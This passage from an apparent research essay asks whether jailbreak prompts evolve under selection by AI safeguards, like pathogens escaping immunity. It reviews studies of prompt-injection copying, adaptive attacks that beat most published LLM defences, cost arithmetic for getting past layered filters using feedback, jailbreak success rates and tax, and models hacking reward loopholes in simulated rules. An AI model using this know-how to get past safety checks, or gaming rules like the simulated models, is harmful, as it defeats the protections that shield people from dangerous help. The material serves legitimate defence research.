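Successful attacks might differ from failed ones in other ways, such as being easier to understand. Chen and colleagues therefore compared cases in which the same text had succeeded against one player and failed against another, and also allowed for who had sent it and which defence it had met. Success still raised the chance of reuse by 7.3 percentage points. They also checked near-misses, in which the model's reply began with "access granted" but went on, so the attacker won nothing. Players were copying attacks that won, and reused only 1.0% of near-misses even though most of these looked like successes to an independent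 reader.

Defences affected which attacks succeeded. Of the players who came back within a week of a break-in, 78% changed their defence. Attacks from the family that had got through then succeeded less often against them, by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players over the same period. Both premises of the selection argument therefore hold in the game, since a change of defence makes a family of attacks less successful and players seldom copy an attack that has failed against them.

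The game makes copying unusually easy, because each victim receives the full text of the attack along with the result. ChatGPT users have to rely on votes and other people's recommendations, which are less accurate. Even so, texts that players had received before they first used them accounted for only 23.2% of the successful attacks in which the model granted access directly. Players also wrote their own defences, so the study can show what happened to an attack against one player who had changed their defence, but not what happens to a family of attacks when thousands of accounts adopt the same one.

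### Attackers and defenders that evolve together

Some researchers now want to build adaptation into the defence. In *R²AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose "safe-by-coevolution", based on how an immune system develops through exposure to pathogens. A system starts with behaviour its developers have verified as within a safety margin. It then learns from simulated attacks, and each upgrade has to stay within the margin. The developers repeat this process for as long as the system is in use. If it does something unforeseen, they halt it, redraw the margin and restart from a verified version.

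Sun and colleagues propose a way to defend a system, and they assume that new attacks will arrive. Their proposal also draws on a different part of immunology from the herd-immunity analogy. They focus on a single system that keeps improving, like one person's immune system, and contrast this with methods in which a population of variants competes.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) did make populations compete, training four attackers and four defenders, all variants of the same language model. In the main experiment, the attackers edited software to hide a security weakness in it, and the defenders reviewed the edits. An attacker scored only if the software still worked, the weakness was real and the defenders tended to miss it. Every 50 rounds, the researchers replaced the weakest variant with a mutated copy of a survivor or a blend of two survivors.

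The share of attacks that got through the defenders' original versions rose from 19% to 37% over the course of training. Against the current defenders it averaged 14% and showed no clear trend, so someone who saw only that figure might have missed the attackers' improvement. The defenders also learned more from attackers that adapted. They judged edits to unfamiliar software correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.8% after training against an attacker that stayed the same (guessing would give 50%).

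The researchers then used the same method for jailbreaks, with attackers rewriting harmful prompts and defenders acting as safety classifiers. On a separate set of test prompts, attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time with no classifier, 8.9% with an existing one called WildGuard and 4.6% with the one that had evolved alongside attackers. More important for the selection argument, evolving against other defenders raised the attackers' success rate against WildGuard from 12.4% to 27.8%.

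This shows that jailbreaks can evolve when success against current defences determines which attackers do well. It can't show that the same happens among people, because Pahwa and colleagues set up the selection themselves. Each attacker also learned mostly through its own training after every batch of attempts, which is closer to one person improving a draft than to many people choosing what to copy. When the researchers stopped both replacing weak variants and rewarding variety in the software experiment, the defenders' accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The attackers in that experiment also learned new ways to hide known kinds of weakness and didn't have to find new kinds.

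An experiment outside jailbreaking suggests why blocking can leave the underlying technique intact. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models learned to exploit loopholes in simulated rules, including rules on drug patents and credit cards, while the simulation kept adding patches. In the drug patent and credit card cases, the models kept the same basic exploit and adapted it to the wording of the patch. Many of the patches addressed the exploit's visible form but not its cause. OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard had a similar weakness, since changing a few words could make a blocked prompt work again.

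### Fashion or selection

Jailbreak prompts can spread and disappear for reasons unrelated to defences. In biology, neutral drift occurs when some variants become more common and others disappear by chance, even if all are equally good at surviving. (Antigenic drift is a different process, which immunity drives.) The counterpart among prompts is fashion, which JailbreakChat's ranking by votes would have amplified. Prompts can also change through discovery, when someone finds a trick and people try it because it is new. Either fashion or discovery would make a fixed detector perform worse over time, as happened in JailbreaksOverTime.

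The view that defences select for new jailbreaks also predicts that blocked prompts will disappear at a higher rate than unblocked ones. Suppose 100 prompts are in circulation, a new safeguard blocks 70 of them, and 50 have vanished a month later. If the safeguard had no effect on which prompts vanished, about 35 of the 50 should be blocked prompts, because 70% of all the prompts were blocked. If 48 of the 50 were blocked, fashion would be a poor explanation for the disappearances.

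The public data do not allow this count. JailbreaksOverTime does not record when a developer blocked each prompt, and the votes behind most of its jailbreaks reflect existing popularity as well as success. Piet and colleagues say that successful jailbreaks evolved as developers trained models to resist the old ones. This is a reasonable interpretation of the change they measured, but changing fashion would also fit the data.

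The collection by Shen and colleagues comes closer because it has both dates and success rates, but they don't match well. The original DAN family gained its last recorded prompt on 11 October 2023, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI's patches may have ended its spread. But success rates collapsed only in the model version of 6 November. In the June version, the average for the 11 largest families was 1.4 percentage points lower than in March. If one typical family had stopped working altogether, the average would have fallen by about six points.

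DAN was not an exception. Six of the 11 largest families gained their last recorded prompt before the November version came out, while the other five kept gaining prompts after it. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT's website between these dated versions, and those changes could have blocked some families without the tests detecting it. People also wrote prompts for other companies' models. Discord and Reddit supplied most of the jailbreak prompts until August 2023, but from September over 75% came from prompt-sharing websites, so a family could seem to die out because its users had moved somewhere the researchers weren't looking.

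The prompts that spread widely weren't much more successful than the rest. On the March version, the average success rate of the largest families was only about four percentage points higher. But 27% of prompts from the large families succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of those from the small ones. Success probably helped a prompt to spread, but many prompts that worked well never spread widely. The March version came before OpenAI's big change. Most prompts still worked then, so users had less reason to be choosy.

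Later evidence casts doubt on the idea that selection keeps shared prompts ahead of defences. *PrompTrend* (2025), which monitored online communities, found that prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. Selection can only favour an escape variant if one exists, and these communities may have had few. People with good jailbreaks may have stopped posting them publicly, as some Discord users were already urging in 2023. The stable complexity that Creo and colleagues report is consistent with both fashion and selection, because a prompt can get past a safeguard without being more complex than the one it replaces.

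Developers could do the count, since they can see which prompts people send and know when each safeguard was deployed. For the November 2023 safeguard, OpenAI could compare the blocked prompts with others that had been equally popular but still worked. If fashion caused the turnover, both groups should have declined at about the same rate. If the safeguard caused it, the blocked prompts should have declined faster, and people should have switched to prompts that it missed.

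## The view that jailbreaks are not escalating

Creo and colleagues looked at real conversations and did not find that jailbreaks were becoming more elaborate. One might expect them to if people had to keep inventing ways past better defences. They conclude that ordinary users are not in an endless arms race with developers, because defences have improved while users' attempts have stayed much the same.

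### Two million conversations

Creo and colleagues combined six public collections containing 2,224,629 conversations. Nearly nine-tenths came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected on a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. A smaller collection, OASST2, also came from the general public. The other three came from people more likely to test a chatbot's limits. Two were from contests at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 and 2024, and the third was from ShareGPT, a site that encouraged users to post their "wildest" conversations.

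The researchers classified conversations using automated scores for toxicity, roughly how abusive, obscene or threatening a text is, and did not try to work out what users intended. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's text scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 failed ones and 2,114,400 normal conversations.

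They drew a sample of about 104,000 from these and calculated twelve measures of complexity. The measures cover the text's length, how varied its vocabulary is, how far a program can compress it, how hard it is to read, and how well a small language model can predict the next word.

Creo and colleagues compared the groups using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen normal conversation, minus the probability that it scores lower. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 means that every jailbreak scores above every normal conversation. They treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

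Across 36 comparisons (three pairs of groups on twelve measures), the mean delta was 0.016. If there are no ties, this means one group scored higher 50.8% of the time. The mean somewhat understates the differences, because positive and negative ones cancel out, but 33 of the 36 were also negligible individually. The three exceptions were all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The jailbreaks were somewhat longer (0.20), with less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and more repetitive text (−0.16). Longer texts tend to repeat more words, so the last two differences may follow from the first.

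Creo and colleagues used only WildChat to study changes over time. The complexity of users' messages hardly changed from month to month, with a mean delta of −0.025. The toxicity of the assistant's replies fell in June 2023 (a delta of −0.217) and stayed lower, apart from a negligible rise in the last month. The researchers attribute the fall to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Creo and colleagues infer that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of ordinary conversation, perhaps because human language and thought are limited. On this view, developers can catch up with everyday users, because defences can keep improving after users reach the limit of their ingenuity. But Creo and colleagues call the balance fragile, because academic researchers may be the only source of really new and complex jailbreaks, and ordinary users could copy a published one before developers respond.

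### What the toxicity rule counts

The player who got crossword answers out of a story about a grandmother would count as a normal user here, because neither the request nor the story is toxic. So would someone who politely asked for help with a cyberattack and received it in a polite reply. A user who swore at a chatbot that swore back would count as a successful jailbreaker, even if they hadn't bypassed any safeguard.

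Some jailbreaks are therefore in the normal group, but they probably make little difference because the group is so large. The more serious problem is that the jailbreak group may consist largely of rude or sexual conversations. It is not surprising if these are about as complex as others, and we can learn little from them about how people get past a safeguard against dangerous help.

The trend over time gives another reason to doubt the rule. The toxicity of WildChat's replies fell in June 2023 and barely changed afterwards, whereas the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested mostly kept working until the November version of GPT-3.5. WildChat may not have used that version, which would explain why toxicity didn't fall again then. But the June fall still seems to have happened because the model became less offensive rather than much harder to jailbreak.

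### One year of one chatbot

WildChat's original release covers 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). That period includes several model updates but ended before Anthropic published its *Constitutional Classifiers* in 2025, so the data can't show how users respond to that kind of defence.

The trend is difficult to extend. A larger release runs to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public version excludes conversations flagged as toxic, so it is missing most of the conversations that Creo and colleagues would count as jailbreaks. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found that after September 2024 the number of conversations rises in huge spikes, many of them made up of templated conversations, as if programs were sending the messages.

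WildChat's users are also not typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that heavy users are particularly dominant in the dataset. This bias may help Creo and colleagues' case. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey, found that people who know more about chatbots jailbreak them more often, so a dataset full of heavy users should be a good place to look for escalation.

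The two DEF CON contests provide one of the few other comparisons over time. They differed from each other more than hackers differed from the general public, with delta reaching −0.45 for length. Creo and colleagues take this as a sign that specialists and ordinary users write in much the same way. But the contests took place a year apart, so the difference could also come from a change in how hackers attack or from different tasks.

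### Complexity and novelty

A new influenza strain has the same genes and proteins as the strain it replaces, slightly altered, and is no more complex. Antigenic drift requires the virus to differ from its predecessors, and a measure of complexity would not detect that difference.

The same is true of prompts. Suppose the newspaper trains its crossword chatbot to refuse stories about grandmothers, and players instead ask for a scene in which a quiz-show host reads out the answers. The new request is about as long as the old one, its vocabulary is as varied, and its sentences are as simple. All twelve measures could stay the same even if the defence blocked every old request and none of the new ones.

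Jailbreaks changed during the period Creo and colleagues studied, if the record Piet and colleagues assembled is representative. The two findings are compatible. To look for drift in WildChat, researchers would need to measure how much each month's jailbreaks differ from earlier ones, then compare that with the change in ordinary conversations, whose topics and slang also shift. To test for selection, they would also need to show that the jailbreaks moved away from whatever the latest update had blocked.

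Stable complexity isn't necessarily good news for defenders either. Escaping immunity can make a pathogen reproduce or spread less well, and escaping safeguards might similarly require a jailbreak to be longer or harder to write. If jailbreaks had got past new safeguards without becoming more complex, escape would have taken attackers little extra effort.

Creo and colleagues' result is evidence against the popular view that each improvement in defence forces the typical user to write a more complex jailbreak. It is weaker evidence about exceptional users, because Cliff's delta compares whole groups. If one jailbreak in a hundred went from average complexity to being more complex than every normal conversation, delta would rise by only about 0.01.

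To check for extremes, the researchers separately tested whether complexity followed a power law, a pattern in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest, as with city populations. No measure of complexity did, and they interpret this as a sign of natural limits. But the two alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no maximum either. The result suggests that extremely complex jailbreaks are rare, but it doesn't show that people can't write them.

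### Simple methods in later traffic

More recent evidence mostly supports the view that real attempts are simple. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 public conversations involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X between March and October 2025. An automated filter flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people then read the flagged cases to see what had led to them. Users had typically asked Grok to play a character, or had sworn at it until it swore back. In one case, a user asked Grok to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words added.

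This supports Creo and colleagues on simplicity but has the same weakness, since the filter looks for offensive language. Migliarini and colleagues found no case of Grok complying with a direct request for something like bomb-making instructions, but people who want such help are unlikely to ask in public, and X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers collected them. The study also reports no trend in how complex the attempts were.

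Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) looked for prompt injections in an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Most were pranks, experiments or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A few tried to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but their methods were still generally crude. The search started from well-known phrases, so it would have missed injections worded in a new way. Google expects these attacks to increase in scale and sophistication as AI agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

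### Whether ingenuity is the limit

People may use simple jailbreaks because they can't think of anything better, as Creo and colleagues suggest, or because simple ones still work. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests in which staff of the US Government Accountability Office tried to get Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to provide information for a bombing or an attack on the power grid. Safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but the testers got past them with common techniques, and each platform produced a viable plan in less than 12 hours. If known methods were still enough in spring 2026, attackers had little need to escalate.

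Attackers can also avoid a strong defence by using a weaker model. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes cyber misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says those two models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may have chosen the easier targets, though Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects.

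Some evidence suggests that most people get stuck when a defence is strong. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on a website that sets puzzles about attacking language models, such as getting one to reveal a secret. About 41% of the users never solved any puzzle, and only 14 of 311 solved the hardest one. But people can use jailbreaks they could not have invented. If the 14 had been jailbreaking a real chatbot and had posted a prompt that worked for everyone, the other 297 could have copied it.

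The same study shows that a prompt's complexity is a poor guide to the effort behind it. One automated attack failed 613 times before it succeeded with a single short line. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. Users who automated at least part of their work solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The users who automated may also have been more skilled or determined, so automation might not explain the whole difference. Only about 5% of efforts to solve a puzzle involved any automation, so its use had plenty of room to grow.

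AI models can now provide the persistence themselves. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) had four models try to talk nine others into answering 70 harmful requests. For 68 of the requests, at least one pairing produced an answer with the highest harm rating. The attacking models mostly used the kinds of persuasion suggested in their instructions and showed "little additional creativity". They made jailbreaking easier for people without expertise but did little to make it more inventive. Results depended heavily on the target. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful answer to only 2 of the 70 requests, and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. The attackers were 2025 models, and newer ones may be more inventive.

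Creo and colleagues' warning about published research has less support so far. Google found few signs that attackers had adopted the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) reports that nearly every jailbreak technique tested was detectable by at least one safety filter, although a given product may not use the filter that works. Creo and colleagues also assume that a dangerous new jailbreak would be a complex one from a laboratory, but DAN, one of the most widely copied jailbreaks, first appeared on a Reddit forum.

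Specialists who attack the best-defended parts of a model report something much closer to an arms race. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes his team's search for universal jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute. On one model, finding a jailbreak took about five hours for the biological misuse that the developer had worked hardest to prevent, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Each time defenders made progress, the team developed more sophisticated attacks, and Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex wherever dedicated attackers try hard. Public chat logs from 2023 and 2024 would contain few such attackers, and most users in them wanted things that developers had guarded far less heavily.

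## The view that attackers design their way round defences

Davies and his team could search for a jailbreak that beat the particular safeguards they faced, so they did not have to wait for a good one to circulate. Researchers call an attack tailored to a specific defence an adaptive attack. If serious attackers work this way, a defence can fail on the day it is released, before anyone has copied a prompt and while hardly any systems use it. Herd immunity would then be a poor model of how jailbreaks escape defences.

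### Image defences that failed on publication

The longest record of adaptive attacks comes from image classifiers. For over a decade, researchers have published defences against subtly altered images, and other researchers have broken most of the ones they examined. These defences were mainly research prototypes, so no population of attackers had been trying to get past them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting altered images, all from papers published the previous year. One method trained a classifier to put altered images in their own category. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack to evade the detector, they succeeded every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than they would have without it. The other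 nine methods also failed against attacks designed for them, although two made attacks on simple images harder. Some of these detectors would still have worked well against someone who could only copy old attacks.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. An attacker can alter an image efficiently by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled the gradient, which did little to make the classifier itself harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradient anyway and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Their paper came out in February 2018, very soon after the defences were published.

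Researchers then began testing their own defences against adaptive attacks before publishing, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round all 13 defences they chose, though nearly all had passed such a test. The defenders had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have beaten all 13. This is fairly direct evidence for design over copying, because the reused attacks failed where purpose-built ones succeeded.

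Some defences did hold up. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered images that are recomputed as it learns. One version still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack, while six of the seven defences that hid the gradient fell below 10%. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains robust but reduces accuracy on ordinary images and protects only against the kind of alteration used in training. Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only some of the changes that are too small for a person to notice.

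The record of attacks on image defences shows that a defence can fail without being widely used, but it is weaker evidence about what criminals would do. A criminal has no reason to attack a defence that isn't in the way. Researchers attack new defences because they can publish a paper if they break them, and they usually have the code and parameters.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took the same approach to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers on most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

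The researchers used four families of search. Gradient methods work much as they do for images. In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks and learns from a score for each one. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model write variations on the promising ones. The fourth family relied on people, over 500 of whom took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. In all four, the attacker proposes an input, scores the result, keeps the best and tries again. For each defence, they chose the methods they expected to work.

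Two of the defences only add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Ready-made prompt injections from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the evolutionary search succeeded over 95% of the time. The benchmark gives an AI agent tasks such as handling messages and travel bookings. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with different defences. The last column includes only cases where the search succeeded within its limit of 800 attempts.

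| Defence | Success of ready-made attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
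| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 46 |

On this model, Spotlighting barely stopped even the ready-made attack. The 1% figure came from a different model, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injections. The ready-made attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without any added defence, so the low rate is mostly due to the training. The search still succeeded against that model 96% of the time.

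Nasr and colleagues also found no measurable difference in which types of attack succeeded between models with the prompting defences and the same models without them. The herd-immunity analogy depends on selection, which requires a defence to change which attacks do better than others. A defence that leaves every type of attack about as successful as before gives none of them an advantage, however many systems use it.

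The competition results support the same conclusion. Participants did not know whether a defence was present. On four of the six models tested with Spotlighting, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. Differences in who attempted each version may explain the increase, but there is no sign that the defence forced participants to find a new kind of attack.

The finding does not hold for all 12 defences. PIGuard and MELON reduced the ready-made attack's success from 30% to zero, while the search still found attacks that worked. Selection can act on this kind of difference. When Nasr and colleagues let the search use a full description of MELON, it soon found a trick that exploited how MELON works, and success against one model rose from 76% to 95%. An attacker would have no use for that trick elsewhere. If MELON were common and people shared their attacks,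 attacks containing the trick should make up a growing share of those in use.

The prompting defences also had some effect. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would overcome this. Between them, the people in their competition succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once, so the comparison favours the people.

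Nasr and colleagues did not test one group of defences, because their attack could not have worked against this group in most of the scenarios they chose. With these defences, an AI agent plans all its steps before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. This suits only tasks that an agent can plan in advance. *APEX* (2026), which describes a newer defence for agents, reports that no adaptive attacks succeeded on two benchmarks and that the agents could still do most of their ordinary work. On another benchmark, the developers' adaptive attack was hardly better than the original attacks, so they left out the result because the test was too weak. The image defences of 2020 had also passed their creators' adaptive tests, so it would be premature to treat APEX as unbreakable.

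Later tests also make the attacker start from scratch against each defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, gives an attacker up to ten rounds to refine an attack on an agent that browses the web. Any attack that succeeds only after refinement must therefore have improved within those rounds, without help from a circulating population of attacks.

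### What a search costs

Mutants of a pathogen arise in proportion to infections, whereas an attacker can produce new variants without any earlier attack having succeeded. If each attempt works with probability q, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/q attempts on average. At a price of c per attempt, the average cost is

c / q.

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each costs one cent. An attacker would spend about $100 on average to get one success, but a 95% chance of success takes about 30,000 attempts, or $300. The calculation doesn't depend on how many systems have the defence or how many jailbreaks are in circulation.

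Feedback can matter even more than price. Suppose a system has two independent layers of defence, each of which lets through one attempt in 10,000. If attackers learn only whether an attempt got past both, the first success takes 100 million attempts on average and costs $1 million. If they can see which layer stopped them, they can get past one layer, keep that part of the attack and then work on the other. That takes about 20,000 attempts, or $200. Pathogens can rarely get past defences one at a time, because a mutant gains little by escaping only some of a person's antibodies.

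Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search depended on such feedback. A separate model scored every attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would have reduced the method to random search. Their reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first against the Data Sentinel defence, but then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defence. Developers can make such a search harder by revealing less about why they blocked a request, or by suspending accounts after repeated attempts.

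### What repeated attempts achieve

The cost formula assumes that q is the same for every request, which is unrealistic. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic to show that an attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 tries. They warn that the arithmetic may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests of varying difficulty. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open-weight model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once when they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and half of them did when another model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing.

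Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what to expect when requests differ. Without a jailbreak, the share of requests that have produced no harmful answer after k tries falls roughly as

C × k^(−ν).

The decline is slow because the model answers some requests safely almost every time, and these make up more and more of what is left. The rarer such requests are, the larger ν is. Adding text that works as a strong jailbreak changes the pattern to

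C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

because even the safest request now has some minimum chance of failing on each try. To see the difference, suppose that ν is 0.5 and an attacker goes from 100 tries to 1,000. Without a jailbreak, the share of requests still holding out falls by about two-thirds. With a jailbreak for which μ is 0.01, it falls by a further factor of about 8,000.

When Halder and colleagues attacked a small Llama model, it switched to the fast pattern, but a stronger OpenAI model stayed in the slow one. The $100 illustration may therefore be far too optimistic for someone who simply repeats an attack on a strong model. If ν is 1 or less and there is no exponential term, the average number of tries needed across all requests is infinite, because the few safest requests dominate the average.

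More computing power doesn't always help an attacker. In March 2026 Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran compared four types of jailbreak by the computation they used, and described the results with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Results from the search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. When more computation stops helping, an attacker needs a better method or a better model to search with.

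AI can increasingly find better attack methods too. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each had to suit its defence. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 real implementations of image defences, and the best agent broke 21% without help. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI research agents produced attack algorithms for language models that outperform more than 30 existing ones, although these algorithms need access to the target's parameters. Automated evolution can also revive old attacks. In *RedDarwin* (2026), Ma, Wu and colleagues used it to improve 44 of 47 published jailbreak methods and raise their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%.

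### Whether escape has a cost

A pathogen that escapes immunity may spread less well as a result. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks is the "jailbreak tax", the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when someone jailbreaks it:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

Researchers cannot easily check whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, and then jailbroke them. The tax is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, counting only the questions it answers once jailbroken. If a model got 90% right before it was made to refuse and 45% after the jailbreak, the tax would be 50%.

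The tax varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B lost about 91% of its accuracy on school maths under a jailbreak that has another model keep rewriting the prompt, but very little under one that fills the prompt with examples of answered questions. Jailbreaks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, and the tax was no lower for larger Llama models than for smaller ones.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. The choice of jailbreaks may partly explain the disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues, because 19 of the 28 used ciphers, some of which the weaker Claude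 models couldn't decode.

The average loss of accuracy across jailbreaks doesn't show whether those that get past a strong defence give worse answers than the ones it stops. Zhu and colleagues tested this against Anthropic's deployed safety classifiers. Some complicated ciphers got past 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Most other jailbreaks rarely got past, however much they reduced accuracy. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text to put in front of a request. It got past 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Among the texts it produced, those that fooled the classifier most thoroughly didn't reduce accuracy any more than the others.

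Escaping the defence with ciphers thus reduced the model's performance, much as escaping immunity weakens some pathogens, but the automated search found a way to avoid this. This is possibly because the added text misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the main model can ignore the text and answer normally. The reduction may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent by 40% on average.

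A high tax might not stop a jailbreak from spreading, either. Players of Tensor Trust, the bank-account game, could see whether an attack had worked, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with chemistry they don't understand can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently. They may recommend a jailbreak because the model stopped refusing, even if its answers were useless.

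### How designed attacks spread

People can copy a designed attack like any other, so selection could still determine which jailbreaks became common even if every new one came from a deliberate search. Vaccines similarly favoured pneumococci that already existed.

Copying also spreads the cost of the search. A single run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking produced 135 texts, and Zhu and colleagues could pick one at random for each question. Anyone who obtained one of these texts could use it without repeating the search. In the earlier illustration, if the attacker shared their $100 jailbreak with 1,000 people, the cost would average ten cents each.

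But the people best able to design a jailbreak may keep it private, as some Discord users were already urging in 2023, and it would then never enter the population on which selection acts. How much this matters depends on the harm. A group that wants help with a biological weapon may need only one jailbreak that works for a few days, whether or not anyone else ever uses it. Large-scale fraud by unskilled people depends much more on which jailbreaks are in circulation.

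Researchers could separate design from selection by tracing where the jailbreaks that work after a developer introduces a new safeguard came from. If most of them closely resemble prompts that were already circulating, selection among existing variants would explain much of the escape. If they appear suddenly, in several unrelated forms, design would be more likely. The text alone might not be enough to tell, because an attack can be entirely new in its wording and still use a technique that its designer learned from somebody else. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing ideas to each defence, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools.

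## Whether AI defences remember past attacks

A jailbreak that gets past a defence keeps working until the defence changes. Pathogens, by contrast, face hosts that change on their own, because the immune system remembers past infections. When a person catches measles, some of the immune cells that recognise the virus survive for decades. If the virus returns, these cells multiply fast enough to stop it before the person falls ill. A vaccine creates the same kind of memory without the disease.

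Each person must acquire immune memory through their own exposure. This memory is specific, so immunity to measles doesn't protect against mumps. It also lasts, although immunity to some diseases, such as whooping cough, fades within years. In the herd-immunity formulas, the immune share p rises because each infection or vaccination makes one more person immune. AI defences acquire and share protection in other ways, so p may behave differently.

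### Models that start afresh

Using a safety-trained model doesn't change its parameters. If the developer does nothing, a jailbreak that works one day will work just as well the next, for the same user or anyone else. Earlier messages in a conversation can affect the model's responses, but the user can always start a new conversation.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much this helps attackers. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in every combination on 21 tasks. In one task the defender had to keep a password secret, and in another it had to judge a research paper without being misled by forged review scores. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and saw the defender's reply to each, while the defender had no record of earlier attempts.

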